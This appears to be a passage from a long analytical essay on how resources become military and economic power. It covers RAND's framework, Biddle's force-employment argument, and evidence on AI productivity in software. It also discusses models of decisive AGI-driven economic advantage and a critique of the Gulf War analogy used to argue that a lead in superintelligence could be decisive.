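Ideational resources have two parts. The first, instrumental rationality, is skill in solving problems. Its indicators include how schools teach mathematics and science and how pupils do in international tests. The second, substantive rationality, is a commitment across government and society to acquiring wealth and power. RAND cites Amilcar Herrera's work on Latin America, where three decades of foreign aid for science produced little. Herrera blamed the kind of society that the elites wanted, which had little use for local research.

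Substantive rationality resembles national will in Cline's formula and is open to the same circular reasoning. It also assumes that every sensible country wants more power. A small, safe country that prefers good hospitals to a strong army would score badly, even though its choice is reasonable.

### How resources become fighting ability

At the third level, the armed forces receive strategic resources from the government: a budget, recruits, bases, research institutions, weapons and a defence industry. Conversion capability turns these into combat proficiency, the ability to carry out military operations of increasing difficulty. Tellis and colleagues divide conversion capability into five components.

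| Component | Meaning | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Threats and strategy | How the armed forces match their means to the dangers they face | Strength of likely enemies, military strategy, the operations it requires |
| Civil-military relations | How political and military leaders share control | Access to national leaders, outside control over budgets and plans, influence compared with other organisations |
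| Foreign military relations | Contact with other countries' armed forces | Attachés, training abroad, combined exercises |
| Doctrine, training and organisation | Principles for fighting, practice in applying them, and the structure of command | How well each suits the operations required |
| Capacity for innovation | Ability to find new solutions as problems change | Threats, ambitions, limits on resources, past failures, senior officers who champion new ideas |

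RAND's diagram joins strategic resources to conversion capability with a plus sign, but its argument implies something closer to multiplication. Tanks with untrained crews are worth very little, and excellent crews without tanks cannot fight an armoured battle.

RAND's framework treats doctrine, training and organisation as more important than the amount of equipment or the number of troops. It cites armies that massed ordinary tanks, supported them with other arms, and beat armies that scattered better tanks in small groups. At American training grounds, the resident units that act as the enemy regularly defeat better-equipped visiting units because the residents practise together constantly. Organisation fails when rulers pick officers for loyalty, or when rigid command structures keep information from the people who need it.

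The evidence on other components was thinner. Tellis and colleagues describe three patterns of civil-military relations, from firm civilian control to open competition between politicians and officers, but add that scholars had done little work on which pattern makes an army more effective. On innovation, some scholars thought that armies change only after a defeat or when politicians force them to. Others thought that officers reform armies from within, provided that younger reformers can win promotion.

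The framework's scale for combat proficiency comes from Jeffrey Isaacson and other RAND researchers. Its nine steps for land forces begin with ambushes and sniping by irregular infantry and end with "knowledge-based warfare", in which an army knows where every unit is in real time. No army had reached the top step by 2000. Each step requires new technology and new skill in combining it with people, and an army has to learn that skill even if it can buy the technology.

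The scale ranks armies by the difficulty of what they can do, not by their chance of winning. The Taliban would have ranked near the bottom in 2001, yet they outlasted the United States in Afghanistan.

### Following one sensor through the levels

If a university laboratory invented a cheap thermal camera that drones could use to find vehicles hidden under trees, the invention might be lost at any level before it affected a battle.

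- **National resources.** The inventors patent the camera, but no company makes it because investors expect few sales. If one does, it needs technicians and germanium, a metal used in night-vision equipment. China, the main producer of germanium, began to restrict exports in 2023.
- **National performance.** The government sees no threat and does not order any cameras. Or it sees one but cannot raise the taxes to pay for them, or gives the contract to a minister's cousin, whose firm delivers faulty ones.
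- **Strategic resources.** The army gets 5,000 good cameras but no spare batteries, no repair workshop and nowhere to practise.
- **Conversion capability.** The army has planned for a war at sea, so the cameras stay in storage. Or the president fears a coup and allows only headquarters to see the pictures. Doctrine may send each picture through four levels of command, so that the artillery receives it 40 minutes late, when a truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be 20 kilometres away. Later the enemy puts out heated decoys, and nobody is responsible for finding an answer.

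Tellis and colleagues cite the RAND analyst Glenn Buchan on the use of expensive American satellites in the Gulf War. The system sometimes worked very well, usually between organisations that had informal arrangements with one another, but other units that could have used the satellite information had no effective way to get it.

These losses affect which step is most worth improving. Suppose there are 100 enemy trucks and the cameras see 90 of them. A third of the pictures reach the artillery in time, and the artillery hits two-thirds of those targets, so it destroys 20 trucks. Perfect cameras would raise that to about 22. Getting two-thirds of the pictures through in time would raise it to 40 with the same cameras.

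### Evidence that conversion matters

The best-known evidence comes from *Military Power* (2004) by Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist. Biddle argues that force employment, meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons, explains the results of battles better than numbers or technology alone.

He argues that since about 1900, firepower has been so deadly that troops in the open do not survive for long. Successful armies responded with a set of methods that he calls the modern system. Attackers spread out, use cover, and advance in small groups while others fire to keep the defenders' heads down. They also combine infantry, tanks and artillery so that each protects the others. Defenders hide too, arrange their positions in great depth, and hold reserves for a counterattack.

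Biddle used statistics, computer simulations and histories of particular battles. In March 1918 the Germans attacked the British in France with similar weapons and only a small overall advantage in numbers. Defenders had usually held in that war, but the Germans used the new methods against a shallow defence and advanced about 40 miles in two weeks. In July 1944, in Operation Goodwood, the British had a large superiority in tanks and aircraft. They sent three armoured divisions, with too little infantry in support, against a deep German defence, and gained about seven miles while losing several hundred tanks.

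Biddle argues that better weapons help most against an army that leaves itself exposed, and he explains the one-sided American victory over Iraq in 1991 this way. Some armies do not adopt the modern system because it is difficult and politically awkward. It requires trusting junior leaders to make decisions, and rulers who fear a coup may not want to give them that freedom.

Biddle's cases support the claim that doctrine and training matter, but provide less evidence about the other components of conversion capability. His theory also explains battles rather than wars. Germany lost men it could not replace in its 1918 advance, and within eight months it had lost the war. And historians who know who won a battle may notice the winner's skill more readily than the loser's.

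Beckley offered a different explanation in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (2010). He compared several hundred battles, mostly from the twentieth century, and found that countries with higher incomes per head generally fought better. When he controlled for income, he found that culture and education no longer made a reliable difference and that democracy seemed, if anything, to make armies worse. If he is right, an analyst could skip much of the RAND framework and use GDP per head, one of the two factors in the proxy for power he proposed in 2018.

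But a statistical link with income does not show how income helps. A rich country can pay for long training, fuel for exercises, spare parts and skilled mechanics. If these make its army better, wealth works partly through conversion. Income also cannot explain every result, since Britain was richer per head than Germany before the war. Tellis and colleagues warned that a poor country with simple weapons and inventive tactics could be a serious military threat. This is compatible with Beckley's result if such countries are exceptions. GDP per head probably gives a good first estimate of the effectiveness of an army nobody has studied. A closer look matters most when two countries have similar incomes or when a poor one has fought unexpectedly well.

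### The trouble with scoring

Tellis and colleagues admitted that the components of conversion capability are mostly qualitative and hard to track. Their appendix of countable indicators lists six for an army's resources and only two for conversion capability: the extent of its training abroad and the number of high-level joint exercises. Neither would show whether officers were appointed for their loyalty or whether the doctrine suits the likely war. They also suggested that readers could treat the list as a rough guide to what matters most. An analyst who did so would mostly be counting resources, as the older indices did.

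The RAND researchers gave no weights or formula, and thought that a weighting system valid for every country might be impossible. They wanted specialists to study a few countries one at a time and supply weights from their own knowledge. This avoids the false precision of Cline's scores, but two specialists can read the same profile and reach opposite conclusions, with no rule for deciding between them. Adding up the indicators would not work either, because it would count some of them more than once. Threats appear under both national performance and conversion capability, and education appears at all three levels.

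At its 2005 workshop with CIA analysts, RAND described power as having three stages: resources, conversion and outcomes. The 2000 framework covers only the first two. The workshop report warned that data could easily overwhelm anyone applying the framework, and advised focusing on the three or four most critical factors.

One group at the workshop wanted to add society-wide indicators of conversion, including corruption, access to foreign capital, trust between citizens, ethnic and class divisions, and the size of the "selectorate", the group to which a leader has to answer. The CIA's analysts had produced the kind of ranking that the framework's designers had avoided. It was based on output, population, military spending and technology, and gave the United States about 20% of world power, the European Union and China about 14% each, and India about 9%. Senior officials in Washington took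 great interest in it.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, returned to the social side of conversion in *The Societal Foundations of National Competitiveness* (2022). He studied powers from ancient Rome to the modern United States and identified seven traits that successful ones tended to share:

- national ambition and will
- a unified national identity
- opportunity shared across society
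- an active state
- effective institutions
- a society that learns and adapts
- diversity and pluralism

Most of these traits belong to what Tellis and colleagues called national performance. Mazarr adds that the traits reinforce one another and that a country can have too much of any of them. For example, ambition can turn into overreach, and an active state can stifle private enterprise. The right amount of a trait is therefore even harder to score than its presence.

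Historical comparisons like Mazarr's are prone to hindsight bias, because scholars already know which countries rose and may find the virtues they expect in them. A fairer test would count the countries that had the same traits but never became powerful. In *The Sources of Renewed National Dynamism* (2024), Mazarr, Tim Sweijs and Daniel Tapia found few clear cases of a great power recovering from a long relative decline.

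## How a technical lead becomes economic output

Tellis and colleagues argued that a lead in a new industry helps to pay for armed forces, which suggests that countries should try to invent first. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Jeffrey Ding think that using a technology well often matters more than inventing it.

### Adopting and spreading a technology

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz proposed that whether an armed force takes up a major innovation depends on its financial and organisational capacity. Financial capacity is whether it can afford to buy and run the equipment, which costs less if firms also sell it to civilians. Organisational capacity is how far it can change the way it recruits, trains and promotes people. Forces find such change easier if they spend money on experiments, define their main task broadly, and have not done things the same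 way for decades.

Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and reorganisation, so few navies mastered them. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the United States and Japan had overtaken it by the Second World War, partly because Britain's air force, not its navy, controlled naval aircraft for most of the interwar period. Suicide bombing, by contrast, costs little but requires a group to recruit and train people differently. Older groups with settled methods, such as ETA in Spain, did not adopt it, while many newer ones did.

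Horowitz's theory therefore predicts that rich states gain most from an innovation that is expensive but fits existing habits. Newcomers have an opening when an innovation is cheap but demands new habits, because old organisations have more to undo. AI fits both descriptions, since few actors can afford to train a leading model but many can afford to use one. Most users are probably limited more by organisation than by money.

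Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about whole economies. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which many industries can use. He argues that a country gains most by spreading such a technology through its economy over several decades, even if somebody else invented it. This takes a large supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local needs, more than a few brilliant scientists. He gives three cases:

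| Period | Country that gained most | What it spread | Where a rival was strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution, from about 1780 | Britain | Iron machinery, installed by many practical mechanics | France had better scientific schools |
| Second Industrial Revolution, from about 1870 | United States | Machine tools and interchangeable parts | Germany led in chemicals |
| Information revolution, from about 1960 | United States | Computers, across offices and services | Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips |

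Japanese firms sold about half the world's chips in the late 1980s, and many Americans expected Japan's economy to overtake theirs, but it never did.

Three cases are too few to rule out other explanations. The United States had a huge home market and cheap coal and iron in the late nineteenth century, and Japan's growth slowed after land and share prices crashed in the early 1990s. A more serious objection for AI is that Ding's argument assumes inventors lose their advantage before it compounds. Anyone could buy a lathe, and lathes could not design better lathes. If the owner of the best AI systems could withhold them from rivals and use them to speed up its research and reorganise its factories, inventing the technology first might also lead to adopting it widely first.

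### Cognition and the inputs it needs

The engineers in Ding's account are complements to the technology they install, because it produces little without them. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. The lower σ is, the more the inputs depend on each other.

Suppose a country makes its output, Y, from cognition, C, and from everything else, K, such as machines, energy, materials and manual labour. If the two have equal weights:

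Y = (½C^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

If C and K are both 1, output is 1. The table shows what happens when cognition grows and K stays at 1.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output when C = 10 | Output when C = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | None |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes 2 ÷ (1/C + 1/K). As C grows, 1/C shrinks towards zero and output approaches a limit of 2K, however clever the country becomes. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × K, so output rises without limit as C grows.

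Which of two countries produces more can depend on the elasticity. Suppose a leader has C = 10 and K = 1, and a rival has C = 3 and K = 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, the rival produces 2.4 and the leader 1.82. At an elasticity of 2, the leader produces 4.33 and the rival 2.47.

K can also grow. At an elasticity of 0.5, the leader would gain much more by doubling K, which raises its output from 1.82 to 3.33, than by raising C from 10 to 100. If C and K both grew tenfold, output would grow tenfold at any elasticity. The ceiling of 2 holds only while K is fixed, and better thinking can help a country raise K by designing machines, finding ore and attracting investment. How fast the ceiling rises depends on how fast people or robots can build things.

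Robert Chirinko's 2008 review of earlier research favoured an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 0.4 to 0.6, while Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated about 1.25 in 2014. Neither estimate is about cognition. Elasticities tend to be higher over long periods, because people have time to redesign their work around whatever has become cheap.

### Evidence from software

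Programming offers more direct evidence, because programmers took up AI early and leave records of each stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, between 2022 and 2026. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The gains shrank at almost every stage between writing code and releasing a product:

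| Stage of work | Output after adopting AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues found that commits, their main measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. They think people are the bottleneck at the later stages of testing, reviewing and deciding what to publish. The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. At that value, the country in the example above could never raise its output above 1.26 by adding cognition alone.

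The comparison between 180% and 30% is not quite fair. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article for MIT's business school, Eastwood points out that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work unsupervised, because these agents cannot release software. Without such agents, coding activity rose by 140%, still far more than 30%. A count of releases also treats large and small updates alike, so it would miss any increase in how much developers put into each one.

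The estimate of 0.25 will probably change over time. The model behind it assumes that human effort at the later stages stays fixed, but developers who write code faster can spend more time on testing, and newer tools may take over some of the reviewing. Demirer and colleagues also warn that their figures may not apply outside software.

Software may go unused even after its release. A study of four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, found more new apps overall from mid-2025, but no rise in total use during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find them. If customers' limited attention is holding back use, then attention is another complement that better programming does not supply.

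### What AI work costs

Beckley's distinction between gross and net resources also applies to AI work. The owner of an AI system has to subtract the cost of computing, checking results, correcting mistakes, and keeping the system secure from the value of its output. Suppose a system does 100 jobs worth $100 each and gets ten wrong. Checkers catch eight, which cost $100 each to redo. The other two reach customers and cost $500 each to fix.

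| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gross value of 100 jobs | $10,000 |
| Computing, at $20 a job | −$2,000 |
| Checking, at $25 a job | −$2,500 |
| Correcting mistakes | −$1,800 |
| Security | −$500 |
| Net value | $3,200 |

If the owner stopped checking, all ten mistakes would reach customers and cost $5,000, and the net value would fall to $2,500. But if the system got only four jobs wrong, the net value would be $5,500 without checking, compared with about $4,300 if the owner checked everything. The two approaches break even at about eight mistakes in 100 jobs. An owner can therefore have good reason to check less as a system improves.

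Rare disasters change this calculation. If one job in 1,000 lets an intruder into the company's network and costs it $1 million, the expected loss on 100 jobs is $100,000, or ten times their gross value. A company could do thousands of jobs before it discovered this risk.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents several of these costs at a mid-sized software firm, following 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, more than double the 21.2 of early 2025.

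AI probably caused only part of that rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to coworkers in the same months, and their preferred estimate was that adoption multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller gains, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers also consider the company an unusually favourable case because it paid for AI tools without limits.

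**Computing.** Monthly spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. At 44 pull requests per developer a month, the April figure works out to about $19 each. If AI multiplied output by 1.46, only about 14 of the 44 were extra, and each extra one cost about $61. That is still cheap, at roughly the cost of an hour of an engineer's time.

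**Checking.** The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold but its reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because volume also grew, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%. Checking is also light in open-source projects, where *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

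The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which suggests no sudden fall in quality. But that share would not reflect faults that nobody has noticed yet, or code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold and new features 2.1-fold. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones introduced by AI.

**Security.** He and colleagues did not measure the cost of security, which is harder to observe. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper by Jackson (2026), uses scenarios to explore how the costs of AI risks could reduce national gains. Jackson argues that a modest advantage in resilience could compound into a decisive one.

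The company's gains also depended on the age of its code. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in collections of code created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Horowitz's theory would predict this difference, but the newer code also used more modern technology, and the researchers could not separate the effect of age from that of technology.

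### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

He and colleagues also found that the gain from AI grew the longer developers used it. A looser estimate than their preferred one put the gain at 1.51 times after three months and 1.99 times after nine. A small lead between countries could likewise matter a great deal if each gain made the next one larger. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built a model for RAND to find out when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work people can, would keep growing. The title refers to a lead that reinforces itself and that the follower cannot close in any useful time.

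The model has two rival blocs and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI (x), how widely they use it (z), and their hardware. When there is enough hardware, and once any head start has faded, two equations govern the lead:

Change in x per year = λₓx + βz

Change in z per year = ρx + λ_z z

The two λ terms describe how each gap changes by itself. A negative λ means the gap shrinks, because followers copy the technology or catch up in using it. β is how much the leader's wider use of AI improves the AI's quality, for example by producing data to learn from, and ρ is how much better quality encourages wider use. The lead grows if λₓ + λ_z is above zero, or if β × ρ is greater than λₓ × λ_z.

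Suppose both λs are −0.2, so that each gap would shrink by about a fifth a year on its own. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than the λs' product of 0.04, and the lead eventually halves about every seven years. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the lead eventually doubles about every seven years. The model measures the lead in logarithms, so doubling a lead of 2 to 1 makes it 4 to 1. The leader can pull away even while its rival keeps copying it.

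A shortage of hardware slows the leader at first, but it does not necessarily help the follower. The leader can spend its higher income on more chips and data centres than the follower can afford, and the shortage then protects its lead.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The blocs converged in 20 to 24% of them, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In 39 to 62%, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

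These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend mostly on the range Sytsma chose for λₓ. He drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the simulations began with a positive value, meaning that better AI speeds up its own improvement enough to outweigh copying. These simulations made up 96% of those that reached a 100-fold gap. The figures imply that only about 5% of the others reached it. The upper limit of 0.50 rests on his assumptions that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for quality, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader.

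The model also leaves out the ceiling from the example above. Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and combines this labour with capital at an elasticity of 1, so neither people nor machines cap output. In an appendix he makes AI an imperfect substitute for people, and concludes that this would weaken the feedback at first but that the weakening would disappear as AI use grew. That is true only if the elasticity between AI and people is above 1. At the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, the effect of extra AI would fade towards zero if human effort stayed the same.

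Sytsma also assumes that the blocs do not trade goods, that catching up never gets easier as the gap widens, and that AI systems work reliably and stay under control. He tested what happens if the follower responds once the leader is five times as rich. Strict controls on the leader's chips and supply chains prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 12% of cases with it. He adds that economic dominance would not by itself let the leader force others to obey.

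A post introducing the report, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, acknowledges that rivals eroded Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors, and that in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to match American models despite export controls. But it argues that a country can catch up in model quality without catching up in income. Ding would agree, though he would expect the advantage to go to whichever country used the models most widely.

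### Could one country outgrow the rest?

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the others. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay from a research group that studies advanced AI, asks whether one country could go further and come to produce almost all the world's output without attacking anyone.

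The argument depends on growth that keeps speeding up. Today a richer country can invest more, but it cannot quickly produce more workers. If AI systems and robots could do all the work, a country could turn output into more labour, which would produce more output and then more labour again. Forethought represents this with the formula Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the speed. The following figures use k = 0.01 and starting outputs of 2 and 1:

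| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

With ordinary growth at equal rates, the ratio would stay at 2. The result therefore depends on growth accelerating, and Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed it up much.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. If the United States, with about a quarter of world output, cut itself off, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would therefore need more than half of world output before cutting itself off. Forethought thinks the leader in AI could reach that share, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce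 more than half. The leader would also have to accept losses while it learned to make things it now imports, such as the machines that print chips.

The objection that Forethought finds most convincing is that rivals can copy the leader's technology. They can hack or spy, train their own models on the answers of an AI system they have paid to use, and take apart any robot they can buy. An American company would also earn most by selling its AI's services to places that already have factories and workers. For example, its AI might show German workers how to build robots with German machines. In terms of the earlier example, C would be American, but much of K would be elsewhere, including new K such as these robots.

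Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading, including a ban on profitable sales by its own companies. It thinks this would most likely happen through a bloc of allies that shuts out authoritarian rivals. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong thought secrets would be easier to keep once only AI systems held the important knowledge. That might stop leaks from laboratories, but buyers could still take robots apart to learn how they work.

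A single company would face a harder task. Forethought puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that had $1 trillion of it, and expected to keep its monopoly on advanced AI for nine more months, would have to double its capital every month to overtake everyone else. Forethought first estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, but later decided that faster doubling was more plausible because AI might by then have improved well beyond AGI. The company would also need the government not to intervene while it built an industrial base that it could convert to making weapons.

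## US offset strategies: turning better technology into military advantage

A country that grows richer than its rivals can pay for better weapons as well as more soldiers. Three times since the 1950s, American defence officials have planned to use superior technology to compensate for an opponent's larger numbers or other advantages. They call such a plan an offset strategy. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, popularised the idea in the late 1970s, and later writers also applied the name to Eisenhower's nuclear policy.

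### Nuclear weapons against larger armies

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, Western governments estimated that the Soviet Union had about 175 army divisions. NATO's members had agreed the year before to raise 96, but soon realized they could not afford that many. Eisenhower expected the rivalry to last for decades and feared that military spending, then about 14% of American output, would damage the economy that paid for it.

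Eisenhower chose to rely on nuclear weapons, in which the United States was far ahead even though it had lost its monopoly in 1949. The stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. It ranged from hydrogen bombs for long-range aircraft to artillery shells for the battlefield. His government announced that it might answer aggression anywhere with massive retaliation at a place of its own choosing.

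The armed forces changed to fit this strategy. The Air Force received the largest share of the budget, and the Army shrank from about 1.5 million soldiers to fewer than 900,000. The Army split each infantry division into five widely spaced battle groups so that one nuclear bomb could not destroy the whole division. Commanders found these divisions hard to control and weak in any fight without nuclear weapons, and the Army abandoned the structure within a few years.

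The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe, and American military spending fell to about 9% of output by 1960. Nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have attacked without the nuclear threat. The threat was of little use in smaller disputes. Eisenhower did not use nuclear weapons to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, and he did not intervene when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956.

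Carrying out the threat would also have ruined the countries it protected. In a 1955 exercise, NATO officers simulated 335 nuclear explosions, most of them over Germany, and estimated that the explosions would kill 1.7 million Germans and wound 3.5 million. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, Europeans had reason to doubt that a president would risk New York to save Hamburg. President Kennedy rebuilt US conventional forces after 1961.

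### Precision weapons, sensors and stealth

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had roughly as many long-range nuclear weapons as the United States, and the Warsaw Pact had about three times as many tanks as NATO in Europe. Brown and his head of research, William Perry, put money into electronics, where American industry had a large lead, instead of trying to match the tanks.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a programme called Assault Breaker in 1978 to stop Soviet reinforcements before they reached the front. It joined several technologies in a chain:

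1. An aircraft's radar finds columns of vehicles far behind the front line.
2. A ground station processes the radar data and sends the location to a missile unit.
3. A missile flies to the area and releases many small bombs.
4. Each small bomb uses its own sensor to find a tank and steer into it.

In a 1982 test in New Mexico, five of these bombs hit five parked tanks. The Pentagon never fielded the whole chain as one system, but the research led to the JSTARS radar aircraft and the Army's ATACMS missile. Engineers were also developing satellite navigation, night sights and the F-117, an aircraft that radar could barely detect.

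The Army changed its way of fighting over the same period. Its 1982 manual introduced AirLand Battle, a doctrine under which commanders would attack the enemy's front and rear at once and junior officers would act without waiting for detailed orders. The draft had ended in 1973, so the Army could train volunteers for longer. It opened a training centre in the California desert where whole battalions fought mock battles and lasers recorded the hits.

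Soviet officers took this seriously. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, warned that new conventional weapons were becoming nearly as effective as small nuclear ones. But NATO and the Warsaw Pact never fought, so the strategy's main test came against a weaker opponent.

### The Gulf War of 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition began bombing Iraqi forces on 17 January 1991, attacked on the ground on 24 February, and stopped 100 hours later with Kuwait liberated.

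| | Coalition | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Troops in the region | About 540,000 Americans and more than 200,000 others | About 540,000 by the Pentagon's wartime estimate |
| Duration | 38 days of bombing, then 100 hours of ground war | The same |
| Deaths | 292 | 20,000 to 50,000 |
| Tanks lost | 31 | More than 3,000 |

The figures for deaths and tanks come from *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series on where AI is heading by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Other estimates of Iraqi deaths are much lower. John Heidenrich, a former military intelligence analyst, argued in 1993 that the number might be as low as 1,500. The Pentagon counted 148 Americans killed in battle, including 35 by friendly fire, and nearly as many deaths from accidents and other causes.

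The size of the Iraqi army is also in doubt. In 1992 a committee of the US House of Representatives estimated that many Iraqi units had never been at full strength. It put the number of Iraqi soldiers in the area at about 362,000 when the bombing began, and estimated that this fell to 183,000 by the start of the ground war, mostly because 153,000 had deserted. If those figures are right, the coalition had about four times as many people in the region as Iraq when the ground war began, although many of the coalition's people were sailors, airmen and support troops.

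### Was technology decisive?

Aschenbrenner argues that the Gulf War shows how a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can be decisive. In his account, the coalition barely matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery, and Iraq had months to dig in. Attackers would normally want three to five times as many troops as dug-in defenders. He credits the coalition's victory to guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, reconnaissance and better tank sights, all of which Iraqis could have understood.

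He then applies the lesson to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He reasons that if billions of automated scientists could do decades of military research in a few years, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might matter as much as the coalition's lead over Iraq did. Such a lead might even allow a first strike that destroyed a rival's nuclear weapons.

Biddle, who holds that numbers and technology matter less than how an army uses them, gave a different explanation in his 1996 article *Victory Misunderstood*. He agreed that the new technology was devastating, but thought it worked so well because Iraqi units made serious mistakes. Instead of digging their tanks in below ground level, many Iraqi crews sheltered behind piles of loose sand, which cannot stop a tank shell and made their positions easier to spot. Units often failed to post lookouts far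 enough forward, so some crews were outside their tanks when the Americans arrived.

The two explanations predict different results in a war with the same technology and a more competent defender. Biddle tested this with a computer simulation of the battle of 73 Easting, in which American cavalry fought Iraq's Republican Guard in a sandstorm. In the real battle, one company-sized unit with nine tanks destroyed about 30 Iraqi tanks in 23 minutes and lost no vehicles. Thermal sights let its crews see through the sand.

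When Biddle corrected the Iraqi mistakes and left the American equipment unchanged, simulated American losses rose steeply. They also rose steeply when he kept the mistakes and took away the advanced equipment. He concluded that the coalition needed both its technology and the Iraqi errors to win so cheaply. A simulation is only as good as its assumptions, but there is evidence from outside it too:

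- Most of the Marines' tanks in Kuwait were M60s, a 1960s design without thermal sights, and they also took very few losses. The Iraqi troops facing them were mostly weaker than the Republican Guard, however.
- In 1999 NATO bombed Serbian forces in Kosovo for 78 days with better technology than in 1991. The Serbs dispersed, hid and built decoys. NATO claimed hits on 93 tanks, but Newsweek reported that investigators on the ground had found only 14 wrecks. Kosovo's woods and hills also made hiding easier than in a desert.
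- Before a battle in Afghanistan's Shah-i-Kot valley in March 2002, American forces searched an area of about ten kilometres by ten with aircraft and drones. Biddle found that they had discovered fewer than half of al-Qaeda's positions before soldiers walked into them.

These cases support Biddle's claim that a defender's skill changes what technology can do, but they do not show that skill would be enough against any technological lead, however large. A sensor that could see through soil would make digging in useless and leave even a well-trained army as exposed as the Iraqis were. Aschenbrenner could also reply that the technology partly caused the Iraqis' mistakes, because weeks of bombing had frightened crews out of their tanks and cut their communications. Biddle's simulation counts against that reply only if a better-trained army could have avoided the mistakes under the same bombing.

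The "20 to 30 years" is less precise than it sounds. Iraq's best tank, the T-72, entered Soviet service less than ten years before the American M1, although many Iraqi tanks were much older. Less than a tenth of the coalition's bombs, by weight, were guided. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government, later estimated that the F-117 hit its targets with 41 to 60% of its bombs, not the 80% the Pentagon had claimed.

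The analogy is also weak on speed. The F-117's experimental predecessor first flew in 1977 and JSTARS was still a prototype in 1991, so even a successful programme needed well over a decade to get from the laboratory to a war. Superintelligence might shorten the research, but armed forces would still have to build the weapons and learn to use them. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to solve the production problem. Autonomous weapons could make training easier, since a company can copy a skill from one drone to a million, while the Army had to train its battalions one at a time.

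### What the victory did not bring

Saddam Hussein stayed in power for 12 years after losing the Gulf War. The United States invaded in 2003 to overthrow him and took Baghdad in three weeks. About 140 Americans had died by 1 May, when President Bush declared major combat over. By the end of 2011, when American troops left, the total was about 4,500.

Controlling a population takes different resources from destroying an army. James Quinlivan, a mathematician at RAND, had compared past occupations and found that the hard ones needed about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. Iraq had about 25 million people, so by that ratio the occupation would have needed about 500,000 soldiers or police. The coalition had roughly 150,000 troops after the invasion, and in May 2003 the American administrator disbanded the Iraqi army, which might have supplied some of the rest.

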